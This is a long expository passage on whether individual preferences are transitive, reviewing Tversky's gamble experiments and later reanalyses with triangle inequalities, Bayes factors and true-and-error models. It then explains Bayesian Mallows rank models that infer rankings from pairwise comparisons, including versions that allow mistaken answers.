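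The cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. When 36 other students tried three versions, 13 met the selection criterion with the original gambles, 6 with larger gaps between the chances of winning and 8 with smaller gaps between the prizes. Tversky claimed only that an experimenter could reliably produce cycles under the right conditions, not that preferences are generally intransitive.

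### Correcting the test

Tversky's significance test was flawed because it compared his statistic with a chi-square distribution, which suits hypotheses that fix a probability at an exact value. Weak stochastic transitivity only restricts probabilities to one side of 1/2, so the statistic follows a different distribution. Tversky also set the degrees of freedom to the number of proportions he had replaced, which he knew only after seeing the data.

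Iverson and Falmagne published a corrected test in 1985, and only one of the five violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found that over the 20 years before their review, more than 600 publications cited the original paper and fewer than 25 cited the correction. The corrected test was conservative, however. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) applied a more accurate method to the same data and found three significant violations.

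### A mixture of orders

Regenwetter and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis behind the test. The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place violates weak stochastic transitivity even though she follows a transitive order every day. They therefore proposed that a person holds different transitive orders at different times, each with some probability, and answers each question according to the order they hold at that moment.

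This account limits the choice probabilities. The reasoning that ruled out momentary rankings for the second adviser, with choice rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, applies to any three items: p(x, z) cannot be smaller than p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality:

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

For the first adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just satisfies the triangle inequality. For the second, it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which violates it. With up to five items, every set of choice probabilities that satisfies all the triangle inequalities can come from a mixture of orders. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

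The five gambles give 20 such inequalities. Tversky's first student broke six of them. For example, the left side for A, C and E is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But chance variation in 20 answers per pair could easily explain excesses of this size (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students broke at least one inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues found one significant violation (p = 0.01) and one borderline violation (p = 0.05).

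They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, with prizes of $22.40 to $28.00, adjusted for inflation. Each student again answered every pair 20 times. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities. The same student did so again with a second set of gambles, all with equal expected values, and nobody did with a third set, whose prizes were goods such as coffees and paperbacks. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations drawn at random from all possible ones, so low power is not an obvious explanation for finding so few.

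Regenwetter and colleagues objected that Tversky had picked the eight students most likely to produce cycles, and that one significant result among 18 volunteers could be chance. Because of this selection, his experiment can't show how common cycles are. The selection matters less when testing whether any individual is intransitive, because he selected the students on one set of answers and tested them on another.

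### Bayes factors and four replications

A non-significant result can mean that a student is transitive or that there are too few data to tell. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober addressed this in 2014 with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor divides the probability of the data under one model by their probability under another, averaging each over all the choice probabilities the model allows. It can therefore be evidence for transitivity as well as against it. Their comparison model put no restriction on the ten choice probabilities. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight students, and against the triangle inequalities for three.

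Ranyard and colleagues obtained very similar Bayes factors and reported them alongside the significance tests. In the last two columns, values below 1 favour the unrestricted model and values above 1 favour transitivity.

| Student | Weak stochastic transitivity, p-value | Triangle inequalities, p-value | Weak stochastic transitivity, Bayes factor | Triangle inequalities, Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
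| 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | <0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 16.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.67 | 18.24 |

The two methods disagree about the first student. Some mixture of orders could plausibly have produced this student's answers, so the significance test does not reject the triangle inequalities. Yet the answers are ten times more probable under the unrestricted model, because most of the choice probabilities that a mixture allows fit them badly. Under both methods, a mixture of transitive orders remains a reasonable explanation for students 2, 4 and 5.

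Beating an unrestricted model is a low bar, since that model predicts nothing in particular. Ranyard and colleagues therefore tested two models that predict cycles. One is a threshold model, a version of the lexicographic semiorder in which the probability of taking the bigger prize jumps at some number of steps. In the other, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and the log-odds of taking the bigger prize change by the same amount with every step. For the first student, the best-fitting log-odds are 2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps), which gives these shares of choices for the bigger prize:

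| Steps apart | Observed | Weighing model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

The preference fades gradually instead of flipping at a threshold. Bayes factors favored the weighing model for five of the six students with cycles and the threshold model for one. Tversky's rule therefore led to the right prediction about cycles but does not seem to describe how most of these students chose.

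Ranyard and colleagues extended the comparison to four replications, by Montgomery (1977), Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), Regenwetter's team and Cavagnaro's team. The table shows how many people had a best-supported model that violates each condition. The candidate models included transitive ones.

| Study | People with data | Violates weak stochastic transitivity | Violates triangle inequalities |
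|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Montgomery | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 41 | 27 |

The first two studies screened out another 26 people, who gave no further data. Without those two studies, the first count is 31 of 77 people, or 40%. The cycles were also predictable. In the four studies with earlier or separate answers from the same people, Ranyard and colleagues used those answers to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. A model that implies violations had strong support for 20 of the 29 people they picked out, but for only 5 of the other 31. Random errors would not carry over between sets of answers like this, although a stable mixture of preference orders could.

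### Separating errors from changes of mind

All these analyses start from the share of times that a person chose one gamble over another. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, showed that such shares cannot settle the question, using two invented people who each answer three pairs 100 times:

| Answers in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the order A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
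| Follow the order C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Follow the order B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Share choosing A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Share choosing B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Share choosing A over C** | 33% | 34% |

The first person's choices are transitive in every round, while the second person's never are. Both sets of shares satisfy the triangle inequality, and no test of the three shares could distinguish the two people. Checking which answers occurred together would distinguish them, but this is no longer possible with the surviving records of Tversky's experiment.

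The triangle inequality can also fail for someone whose preferences are transitive but who makes errors. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a hypothetical person with one fixed order who errs 10% of the time on two pairs and 30% of the time on the third. The resulting choice shares are 90%, 90% and 70%, the same as the second adviser's, so that adviser might have a fixed order and sometimes misremember it.

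The mixture account does not allow for mistaken answers, and its statistical test assumes that each answer is independent of the others. Birnbaum found evidence against independence in the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds of answers resembled each other less the further apart they were, as if preferences had drifted during the experiment. Regenwetter and several co-authors disputed this line of criticism in 2013, and Birnbaum rejected their objections.

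His alternative, the true-and-error model, separates slips from changes of mind by asking the same question twice in one session. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a session but may change between sessions, and that each answer misses the true preference with probability e, which is below 1/2 and can differ from pair to pair. If the person truly prefers x to y in a share p of sessions, then

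- the probability of choosing x both times is p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- the probability of giving two different answers is 2e(1 − e).

The second formula does not contain p, so we can calculate the error rate directly from the rate of reversals within sessions. Suppose two people each choose x 66% of the time. One always prefers x but errs 34% of the time, so she gives two different answers in 45% of sessions. The other prefers x in 70% of sessions and errs 10% of the time, so she gives two different answers in 18% of sessions.

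Three pairs allow eight possible sets of true preferences: six rankings and two cycles. Asking each pair twice per session gives 64 possible combinations of answers, and their frequencies are enough to estimate how often each set applies and the error rate for each pair. To test transitivity, the analyst sets the probabilities of the two cycles to zero and measures how much worse the model fits. Cycles in the answers count as evidence of intransitive preferences only if errors at the estimated rates cannot explain them.

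This method found few cycles with gambles like Tversky's. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) asked 327 people about each pair twice and multiplied the prizes by 100 in one condition. Error rates ranged from 4% to 13%, and the estimated share of people with truly intransitive preferences was about 1% for the three gambles analysed this way.

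They also tested the proposed rule directly. 95% of people preferred a gamble that pays $4.25 with probability 0.05 and $3.25 otherwise to one that pays $7.25 with probability 0.05 and $1.25 otherwise. When the probability of the larger prize rose to 0.95 in both gambles, only 7% still preferred the first. A lexicographic semiorder cannot explain this change, because it ignores any feature that two gambles share. Consistent with this result, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule of this family. Birnbaum later pointed out that the weighing model has the same defect.

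Birnbaum nevertheless suspects that some of the original cycles were real, and suggests that two discs with nearly equal black sectors may have looked identical. A student who couldn't tell them apart would choose the bigger prize every time. The resulting cycle would be repeatable, like a preference, but would come from an error of perception.

### Twenty-two people and sixty answers per question

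To find out whether individuals are ever truly intransitive, Birnbaum used gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed in 2018. In each gamble, a red, white or blue marble decides the prize, and all three colours are equally likely. One set of three was:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. This is Condorcet's paradox with colours in place of voters. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose in a cycle.

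Twenty-four students answered questions about four such sets online in April 2020. Within two hours, they saw every pair 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum excluded two students whose answers were close to random. Twenty of the remaining 22 had a transitive order as their most common pattern, but seven of the 22 were significantly intransitive at least part of the time. Cycles made up about 14% of the estimated true preferences, and error rates averaged below 10%.

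One student followed the predicted cycle an estimated 95% of the time. Another began with mostly transitive answers, then gave the same cycle both times for all four sets in each of the last eight sessions. The overall choice shares of the second student and two others among the seven satisfy the triangle inequality for every set, so the older test would have missed all three.

The study has weaknesses. The true-and-error model fitted three of the 22 students poorly, including the one who switched to cycles. When the experiment offered a plainly worse gamble, five students chose it more than half the time, apparently because they always took the less variable option. Birnbaum acknowledges that the design may have led some people to construct strategies, including intransitive ones, that they would not use elsewhere. Still, random slips cannot explain eight sessions of identical cycles.

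### What happens when every cycle counts as a mistake

If each person has one fixed ranking, each of the 64 consecutive cycles in those eight sessions must contain at least one mistake. If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every question, the chance of a particular cycle is at most 4/27, or about 15%, which occurs when the mistake rate is 1/3. The chance of 64 in a row is then at most about 1 in 10⁵³.

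With fewer answers, the model fails less visibly, by raising its estimate of the mistake rate. If a student applies Tversky's rule flawlessly to the five gambles, with a threshold of 2/24, every possible ranking contradicts at least three of the student's ten answers. The model would therefore estimate a mistake rate of about 30% for a student who made no mistakes.

Regenwetter and colleagues note that Sopher and Gigliotti, who assumed in 1993 that nobody has cyclic preferences, needed error rates above 25% to explain their data. In an invented example with 200 rounds of answers, Birnbaum found that the best transitive model required error rates of 18%, 34% and 50% on the three pairs, and still fitted badly. An error rate of 50% means that the answers carry no information about the preference on that pair. A model in which the person truly had a cyclic preference in two-thirds of the rounds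 fitted almost perfectly, with error rates of about 20%.

An inflated mistake rate also weakens the evidence from a person's other answers. If mistakes occur 10% of the time, choosing A over B makes the odds that A ranks higher 9 times as large. At 30%, it makes them only 2.3 times as large. The estimated ranking for someone who follows an intransitive rule will therefore be more uncertain and depend more on other people's answers.

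The assumption of transitive preferences looks tolerable for most people, since the majority kept a transitive order most of the time even when choosing between gambles designed to produce cycles. Repeating a few questions would help to identify the exceptions. If an assessor reverses 18% of their answers when asked again in the same session, their error rate is about 10%. A fitted mistake rate of 30% must then reflect something other than slips, such as an intransitive rule or an order that changed along the way. When each pair comes up only once, reversals can't be observed, and a high mistake rate could equally be due to carelessness.

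## 2014 to 2018: Bayesian Mallows models for consistent pairwise answers

Estimating how often people contradict their own rankings requires a model of those rankings. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) introduced one that infers a complete ranking for each assessor from a few pairwise answers. The final version, published in 2018, still assumes that assessors always answer in line with their rankings.

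### The model and its priors

Each assessor j has a complete ranking R_j, and these rankings scatter independently around the consensus ranking ρ. The probability of a particular ranking r is

P(r | α, ρ) = exp(−(α/n) × d(r, ρ)) / Z_n(α).

This is the exponential form of the model Mallows derived in 1957, but the distance d no longer has to be the Kendall distance.

Vitelli and colleagues give every consensus ranking ρ the same prior probability, 1/n!. An analyst with a prior guess could instead use a Mallows distribution centred on it, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary assessor who reported the guess as a ranking. For α, Vitelli and colleagues use an exponential prior with density λ exp(−λα) and λ set to 0.1 or 0.05. Its mean is 10 or 20, so it is fairly flat over the values their data supported, which were usually below 5. In simulations with 20 items, raising λ from 0.1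 to 10 made almost no difference, except when there were only 20 assessors and they agreed weakly.

If the assessors report complete rankings, the posterior probability of ρ and α is proportional to

π(ρ) × π(α) × exp(−(α/n) × Σ d(R_j, ρ)) / Z_n(α)^N,

where π denotes a prior and the sum runs over the N assessors.

An MCMC algorithm samples from this posterior, updating ρ and α in turn. It updates ρ with a "leap-and-shift" move, which picks an item at random, moves it by at most L places, and shifts the items in between by one place to close the gap. With L = 2, for example, D can move from fourth place to second in the ranking A, B, C, D, E, which gives A, D, B, C, E. Small moves like this have a reasonable chance of acceptance. A completely new random ranking would usually fit the data far worse, so it would rarely be accepted.

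### Choosing a distance

The distance must be right-invariant, which means that renaming the items doesn't change it. If two rankings are four units apart, they remain four units apart when items A and B swap names in both. This is why Z_n(α) is the same for every ρ.

A distance that counted item A's displacement twice would not have this property. If the footrule distance for three items were modified this way, the six rankings would be at distances 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 6 from the ranking A, B, C, but at distances 0, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 from B, A, C. The normalizing constant would then depend on A's position in ρ. With a right-invariant distance, Z_n(α) cancels whenever the computer compares two candidates for ρ at the same α, and the analyst can calculate it before collecting any data.

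Many distances are right-invariant, and rankings that are similar under one can be dissimilar under another. The table compares the ranking (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) with (5, 2, 3, 4, 1), which swaps the best and worst items, and with (2, 1, 4, 3, 5), which swaps two pairs of neighbours. Each distance is divided by its largest possible value for five items.

| Distance | What it counts | (5, 2, 3, 4, 1) | (2, 1, 4, 3, 5) |
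|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | Pairs in opposite orders | 7/10 = 0.70 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Footrule | Differences in rank | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Spearman | Squared differences in rank | 32/40 = 0.80 | 4/40 = 0.10 |
| Cayley | Fewest exchanges of two items | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Hamming | Items whose rank differs | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Crispino and colleagues use the first comparison to show that the right distance depends on the application. If the numbers are two people's rankings of five films, each person's favourite is the other's least favourite, so a large distance makes sense. If they are the positions of genes on two genomes, a single exchange separates the genomes, and the Cayley distance reflects that. The second comparison shows that the Cayley distance would be a poor measure of differences in taste, because it gives two minor disagreements a larger value than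 a swap of best and worst.

In *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024) recommend the footrule, Kendall and Spearman distances for preferences, and the Hamming distance for problems such as matching noisy sensor readings to known objects. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also notes that the Cayley and Hamming distances usually come from combinatorics rather than the study of decisions.

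Analysts can also estimate the distance from data. Alimohammadi and Asgari raise each item's difference in rank to a power q and add up the results, which gives the footrule distance when q = 1 and the Spearman distance when q = 2. They first find the central ranking, then choose q and the precision to match the distances in the data. For rankings of American college teams, they estimated q at about 1.09 in basketball and 0.44 in football. Moving a team ten places therefore adds about 12 times as much to the distance as moving it one place in basketball, but only 2.8 times as much in football, where big upsets are more common.

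They replace the Kendall distance partly because exchanging the top two results of a web search matters more than exchanging the 91st and 92nd. Their family does not capture this, because exchanging two neighbours in the central ranking adds exactly 2 to the distance, whatever their positions and the value of q. The method also needs complete rankings, so it does not apply directly to pairwise answers.

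### Computing Z_n(α) for the footrule distance

The Kendall distance has a short product formula for Z_n(α), but the footrule distance, which Vitelli and colleagues prefer, has none. They save work by grouping the rankings by distance. With three items, one ranking is at distance 0 from the centre, two are at distance 2 and three are at distance 4, so

Z_3(α) = 1 + 2e^(−2α/3) + 3e^(−4α/3).

With 50 items, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ rankings but only 626 possible distances, the even numbers from 0 to 1,250. The hard part is counting how many rankings lie at each distance. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these counts for up to 50 items.

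For longer lists, Vitelli and colleagues estimate Z_n(α) by importance sampling, which draws rankings from a simpler distribution and corrects for the difference:

1. Put the items in a random order.
2. Give each item in turn one of the ranks still free, choosing a rank k places from its consensus rank with probability proportional to exp(−αk/n).
3. Divide exp(−(α/n) × d) for the finished ranking by the probability of drawing it in this way.
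4. Average the results over many rankings.

With 100 items, increasing the number of samples from 10 million to 100 million changed the estimate by at most 0.4%. The computer repeats the calculation for a range of α values before the analysis, then looks up the results as needed.

Errors in estimating the normalizing constant Z_n(α) have little effect on the consensus ranking ρ. The constant cancels at any fixed α, so an error can only shift posterior weight between values of α. In simulations with 20 items, an estimate from 10,000 samples gave the same posterior distribution for ρ as the exact constant.

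For very long lists, Mukherjee (2016) published an approximation that becomes accurate as the number of items grows. The R package *BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) includes all three methods. Alimohammadi and Asgari have since found an algorithm that approximates the constant to any chosen accuracy in a reasonable time when q is at least 1. Items rarely land far from their central rank, so the algorithm ignores the rankings in which they do.

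The constant still affects which distance researchers choose. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) calls the footrule distance well motivated but uses the Kendall distance, partly because the footrule constant was intractable in its more complex model.

### From pairwise answers to complete rankings

When assessors only compare pairs, nobody observes R_j. The model treats it as another unknown and gives positive probability only to rankings that agree with all of the assessor's answers.

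Suppose an assessor compares some of five items and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to D, but never sees E. Transitivity implies a fourth preference, for A over C, and the four preferences together form the transitive closure. Among A, B, C and D, A must come first and B must come before C, which leaves three possible orders. E can then take any of five places, so 15 of the 120 rankings are compatible with the answers.

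The likelihood for this assessor is the total Mallows probability of those 15 rankings. With many items the list of compatible rankings is far too long to add up, so the computer draws samples from it instead. Starting from any compatible ranking, it repeats three steps for each assessor:

1. Pick an item at random and use the closure to find the places it can take. In the ranking A, B, E, C, D, item B must stay below A and above C, so it can be second or third.
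2. Choose one of these places at random and shift the items in between. Moving B to third place gives A, E, B, C, D.
3. Accept or reject the new ranking according to its distance from the current ρ.

If ρ is currently A, B, C, D, E, the move in this example increases the footrule distance from 4 to 6. With α = 3, the computer accepts it with probability exp(−(3/5) × 2), or about 30%. It always accepts moves that bring the ranking closer to ρ. After updating every assessor's ranking, the computer updates ρ and α as if the sampled rankings were data. Statisticians call this data augmentation. The consensus and the missing preferences the model fills in for each assessor therefore influence each other.

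Vitelli and colleagues tested the predictions on 200 simulated assessors, who each compared about 20 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 items. The model predicted 75% of the missing preferences correctly. Its probabilities were also well calibrated. Predictions made with 70% to 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. The assessors came from three groups with different tastes, and a version of the model with three consensus rankings was right 79% of the time.

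To test the model on real data, they converted film ratings by 6,004 users into pairwise preferences and held back one preference per user. For 88% of users, a version with five user groups gave the held-back preference a probability above one half. However, preferences derived from ratings cannot form a cycle, so this test did not include the main difficulty of pairwise data.

### Building compatible rankings by repeated insertion

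Lu and Boutilier use the same closure but build each compatible ranking from scratch. They start from repeated insertion, a method that Doignon and colleagues published in 2004. It adds items one at a time in consensus order, as in the derivation of the product formula for Z, and puts the i-th item into place j with probability

φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)), where φ = exp(−α/n).

The probability of inserting an item at a given position falls by a factor of φ for each existing item that the new item passes. Unlike Mallows's own procedure, repeated insertion never produces a cycle, so it never has to start again.

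To respect an assessor's answers, Lu and Boutilier's sampler, AMP, rules out places that would contradict the closure and rescales the probabilities of the others. This is fast but only approximately correct. In their three-item example, the consensus ranking is A, B, C and the assessor prefers A to C. With φ = 1/4, the probabilities are:

| Ranking | Exact | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 66.7% | 64% |
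| A, C, B | 16.7% | 16% |
| B, A, C | 16.7% | 20% |

AMP places B before it uses the answer about C, so it ranks B above A 20% of the time, as it would without that answer. Calculating the exact insertion probabilities is at least as hard as counting all the compatible rankings, which has no known fast method in general.

The errors can be much larger. Suppose all rankings of ten items are equally likely beforehand and the assessor has put every item except A in order. A should then be equally likely to take each of the ten places. But if AMP inserts A first, A ends up at the top 50% of the time and at the bottom only 0.2% of the time. Lu and Boutilier found AMP accurate in their experiments, and they also give a slower version that corrects the errors by accepting or rejecting each ranking AMP produces.

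Repeated insertion relies on the Kendall distance because the disagreements that each insertion creates add up to that distance. An item's footrule displacement, by contrast, is not settled until every other item is in place. Lu and Boutilier also search for the single best-fitting consensus, so their method does not measure how uncertain that consensus is. Vitelli and colleagues' sampler works with any right-invariant distance and returns a full posterior distribution, but it moves slowly through the possible rankings when there are many items. They suggest that it may not be feasible with 10,000 items or more.

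### Turning samples into one list

A posterior distribution over rankings is hard to read, so Vitelli and colleagues summarise it as a cumulative-probability consensus ranking. The item most likely to rank first goes first. Of the remaining items, the one most likely to rank first or second goes second, and so on.

Suppose that 100 samples of ρ consist of A, B, C 40 times, B, A, C 30 times and B, C, A 30 times.

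| Item | Ranked first | Ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 30 |

The consensus ranking is B, A, C. B comes first, with a probability of 60%, and A comes second because it is more likely than C to be in the top two. The most frequent single ranking is A, B, C, even though A ranks first in only 40 of the samples.

In simulations with ten items and 100 assessors, the cumulative-probability consensus was usually slightly closer to the true ranking than the alternatives. With α = 2, it put an average of 1.7 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.8 for the most probable ranking and 2.3 for ordering the items by average rank. With α = 1, it got 5.3 pairs wrong, compared with 5.4 for ordering by average rank. The simulated data came from a Mallows model, which favours the method. Its main benefit is the probability it attaches to each place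 in the ranking.

### Sixty people and fifteen beaches

Vitelli and colleagues also collected pairwise answers from 60 people about photographs of 15 tropical beaches. The beaches ranged from an isolated shore (B9) to the seafront of a large hotel (B2). Each person saw a random 25 of the 105 possible pairs and chose the beach they would prefer for their next holiday. Seven people skipped some questions, but the method allows missing answers.

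Drawing a million samples took less than two minutes. The posterior mean of α was 3.38, with a 95% interval from 2.94 to 3.82. At that value, a ranking that differs from the consensus only by swapping two neighbouring beaches is 64% as probable as the consensus, so individual tastes varied considerably.

| Places | Cumulative-probability consensus | Bradley-Terry ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | B9, B6 | B6, B9 |
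| 3–4 | B3, B11 | B3, B11 |
| 5–7 | B15, B10, B1 | B10, B15, B1 |
| 8–10 | B13, B5, B7 | B5, B7, B13 |
| 11–15 | B8, B4, B14, B12, B2 | B4, B8, B14, B12, B2 |

The two rankings disagree on only five of the 105 pairs. In each of these pairs, the Mallows model gives both beaches the same 95% interval. For example, the interval for B13, B5 and B7 is eighth to tenth. B9 is first with a probability of 81%, so the data do not firmly rule out B6, which the Bradley-Terry model ranks first.

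The individual rankings contain information that is missing from the consensus. B5 came only ninth overall, but for four people the probability that it was in their top three was close to 1. A travel agent who relied on the consensus would not offer them B5.

Nine of the 60 people gave answers that contained a cycle, and Vitelli and colleagues removed the cyclic patterns before the analysis. The proportion is much lower than in the listening experiment, where 37 of 46 people contradicted themselves, but the beach study gave people fewer opportunities to do so. Its 25 random pairs out of 105 include all three pairs from about 6 triads on average, while the listeners' 30 pairs out of 66 include all three from about 20.

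### What a single cycle does to the likelihood

The removal was necessary because the model gives an answer probability 1 if it agrees with the assessor's ranking and 0 if it doesn't. The model therefore treats a mistake that creates no cycle as the assessor's true preference.

A mistake that creates a cycle makes the analysis impossible. If one person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, the likelihood of their answers is zero for every value of ρ and α. The likelihood for the whole group is the product of the individual likelihoods, so it is also zero, even if everyone else answered consistently.

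Deleting one of the three answers makes the likelihood positive again, but only one order of A, B and C then fits the remaining two, and that order depends on which answer the analyst deletes. Deleting all three leaves every order possible and discards the evidence against the three orders that contradict two of the answers.

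## 2017 to 2019: adding a probability of mistakes

An analyst can keep all three answers in a cycle if the model gives each answer some chance of being wrong. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data*, add that chance to the model of Vitelli and colleagues. They first released the work as a preprint in 2017. Their model has three levels:

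1. The group has a consensus ranking, ρ.
2. Each assessor j has an individual ranking, R_j, drawn from a Mallows distribution with centre ρ and precision α.
3. For each pair, the assessor compares the two items' places in R_j and reports the higher one, but sometimes reports the wrong one.

The analyst sees only the reported answers. In this model, person j's taste differs from the group's when R_j differs from ρ, and person j makes a mistake when an answer contradicts R_j. Someone who sincerely prefers the group's least popular item is therefore not making a mistake.

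### One probability for every mistake

The simpler version of the third level uses a single mistake probability, θ, for every assessor and every pair. Suppose an assessor gives M answers, and k of them contradict a candidate ranking r. If r is the assessor's true ranking, the probability of those answers is

P(answers | r, θ) = θ^k × (1 − θ)^(M − k).

With θ = 0.1, each extra contradicted answer makes the data nine times less probable. Omitting Mallows's third step and replacing p with 1 − θ gives the same likelihood, except that here r belongs to one person rather than to the whole group.

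Because nobody observes the individual ranking, the assessor's contribution to the overall likelihood is an average over all n! possibilities:

P(answers | ρ, α, θ) = Σ P(r | ρ, α) × θ^k(r) × (1 − θ)^(M − k(r)),

where k(r) is the number of answers that r contradicts. When θ = 0, every ranking with a contradiction drops out of the sum, which leaves the earlier model for consistent answers. When θ is above zero, every term is positive, so no set of answers can make the likelihood zero.

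Crispino and colleagues restrict θ to values from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5. Within that range they use a truncated Beta prior, with density proportional to

θ^(κ₁ − 1) × (1 − θ)^(κ₂ − 1).

Setting κ₁ = κ₂ = 1 makes all allowed values equally probable. The prior for α is a gamma distribution, and every consensus ranking has the same prior probability.

They set the upper limit so that mistakes are less common than correct answers and so that the data identify the parameters. The limit is needed for identification because reversing every ranking, including ρ, and replacing θ with 1 − θ leaves the likelihood unchanged. Each individual ranking is still the same distance from the consensus, and an answer that used to be correct is now a mistake with the same probability as before. Without the limit, a group that likes A best and errs 10% of the time would be indistinguishable from a group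 that likes A least and errs 90% of the time.

### Working through a cycle

For the assessor who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, suppose the consensus ranking is A, B, C, the distance is Kendall's, α/n = 1, and the probability of a mistake is θ = 0.1. Each pair on which a ranking disagrees with the consensus multiplies the ranking's Mallows probability by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The likelihood of the assessor's three answers is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 if the ranking contradicts one of them and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 if it contradicts two.

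| Ranking | Distance from consensus | Mallows probability | Answers contradicted | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.486 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.736 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.066 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.066 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.179 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.179 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.024 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

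If all six rankings had been equally probable beforehand, the first three would have tied at 30% each and the others would have had 3.3% each. The consensus breaks the tie by making A, B, C about 7.4 times as probable as either of the other two rankings that contradict only one answer.

The posterior also gives the probability that each answer was a mistake. "C over A" is wrong if the assessor really ranks A above C, as in the first, fourth and fifth rows, whose probabilities add up to about 80%. Each of the other two answers has a 13% chance of being wrong. If the assessor had only compared A and C, the probability that "C over A" was a mistake would have been 38%, and an unusual taste would have been the better explanation. The other two answers make that explanation much less plausible.

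The consensus doesn't resolve every cycle. Suppose another assessor in the same group gives the reverse cycle: B over A, C over B, and A over C. The ranking A, B, C contradicts two of these answers, while A, C, B and B, A, C contradict one each. The last two rankings are equally close to the consensus, so each has a probability of 40%, and A, B, C falls to 12%.

Cyclic answers also provide a little evidence about the consensus. With the same values of α and θ, the first assessor's cycle is 1.5 times as probable if the consensus is A, B, C as it is if the consensus is C, B, A. If the assessor's answers had all been consistent with A, B, C, the ratio would have been 12. The cycle is equally probable under A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so no number of identical cycles could help identify which of these three is the consensus.

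### More mistakes between close items

A constant θ means that an assessor is as likely to confuse their favourite and least favourite items as two neighbours. Crispino and colleagues therefore offer a logistic version, in which the log-odds of a mistake are

−β₀ − β₁ × (d − 1)/(n − 2),

where d is the number of places between the two items in the assessor's own ranking. For neighbours, d = 1 and the log-odds are −β₀. For the first and last items, d = n − 1 and the log-odds are −β₀ − β₁. Both parameters have gamma priors, which allow only positive values. A positive β₀ keeps the mistake rate for neighbours below one half, and a positive β₁ makes it fall as the items get further apart. With twelve items, β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 2, for example, the mistake rate is 27% for neighbours, 10% for items seven places apart and 5% for the first and last. If β₁ is zero, the logistic version reduces to the constant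 one.

The logistic version better fits the evidence that people err more often when two options are close in value. It can also reverse the interpretation of a cycle. The table below repeats the calculation for the first assessor with the same consensus and α, but with two sets of mistake rates that the logistic version allows.

| Ranking | All pairs 10% | Neighbours 20%, first and last 5.9% | Neighbours 30%, first and last 5% |
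|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 74% | 49% | 25% |
| B, C, A | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| C, A, B | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| A, C, B | 3% | 18% | 32% |
| B, A, C | 3% | 18% | 32% |
| C, B, A | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |

If the true ranking is A, B, C, the cycle contains one mistake, between the first and last items. If it is A, C, B, the cycle contains two mistakes, both between neighbours. Under a constant θ, one mistake is always more probable than two. In the last column, the two mistakes between neighbours are together more probable than the one between the first and last items, so A, B, C is no longer the most probable ranking.

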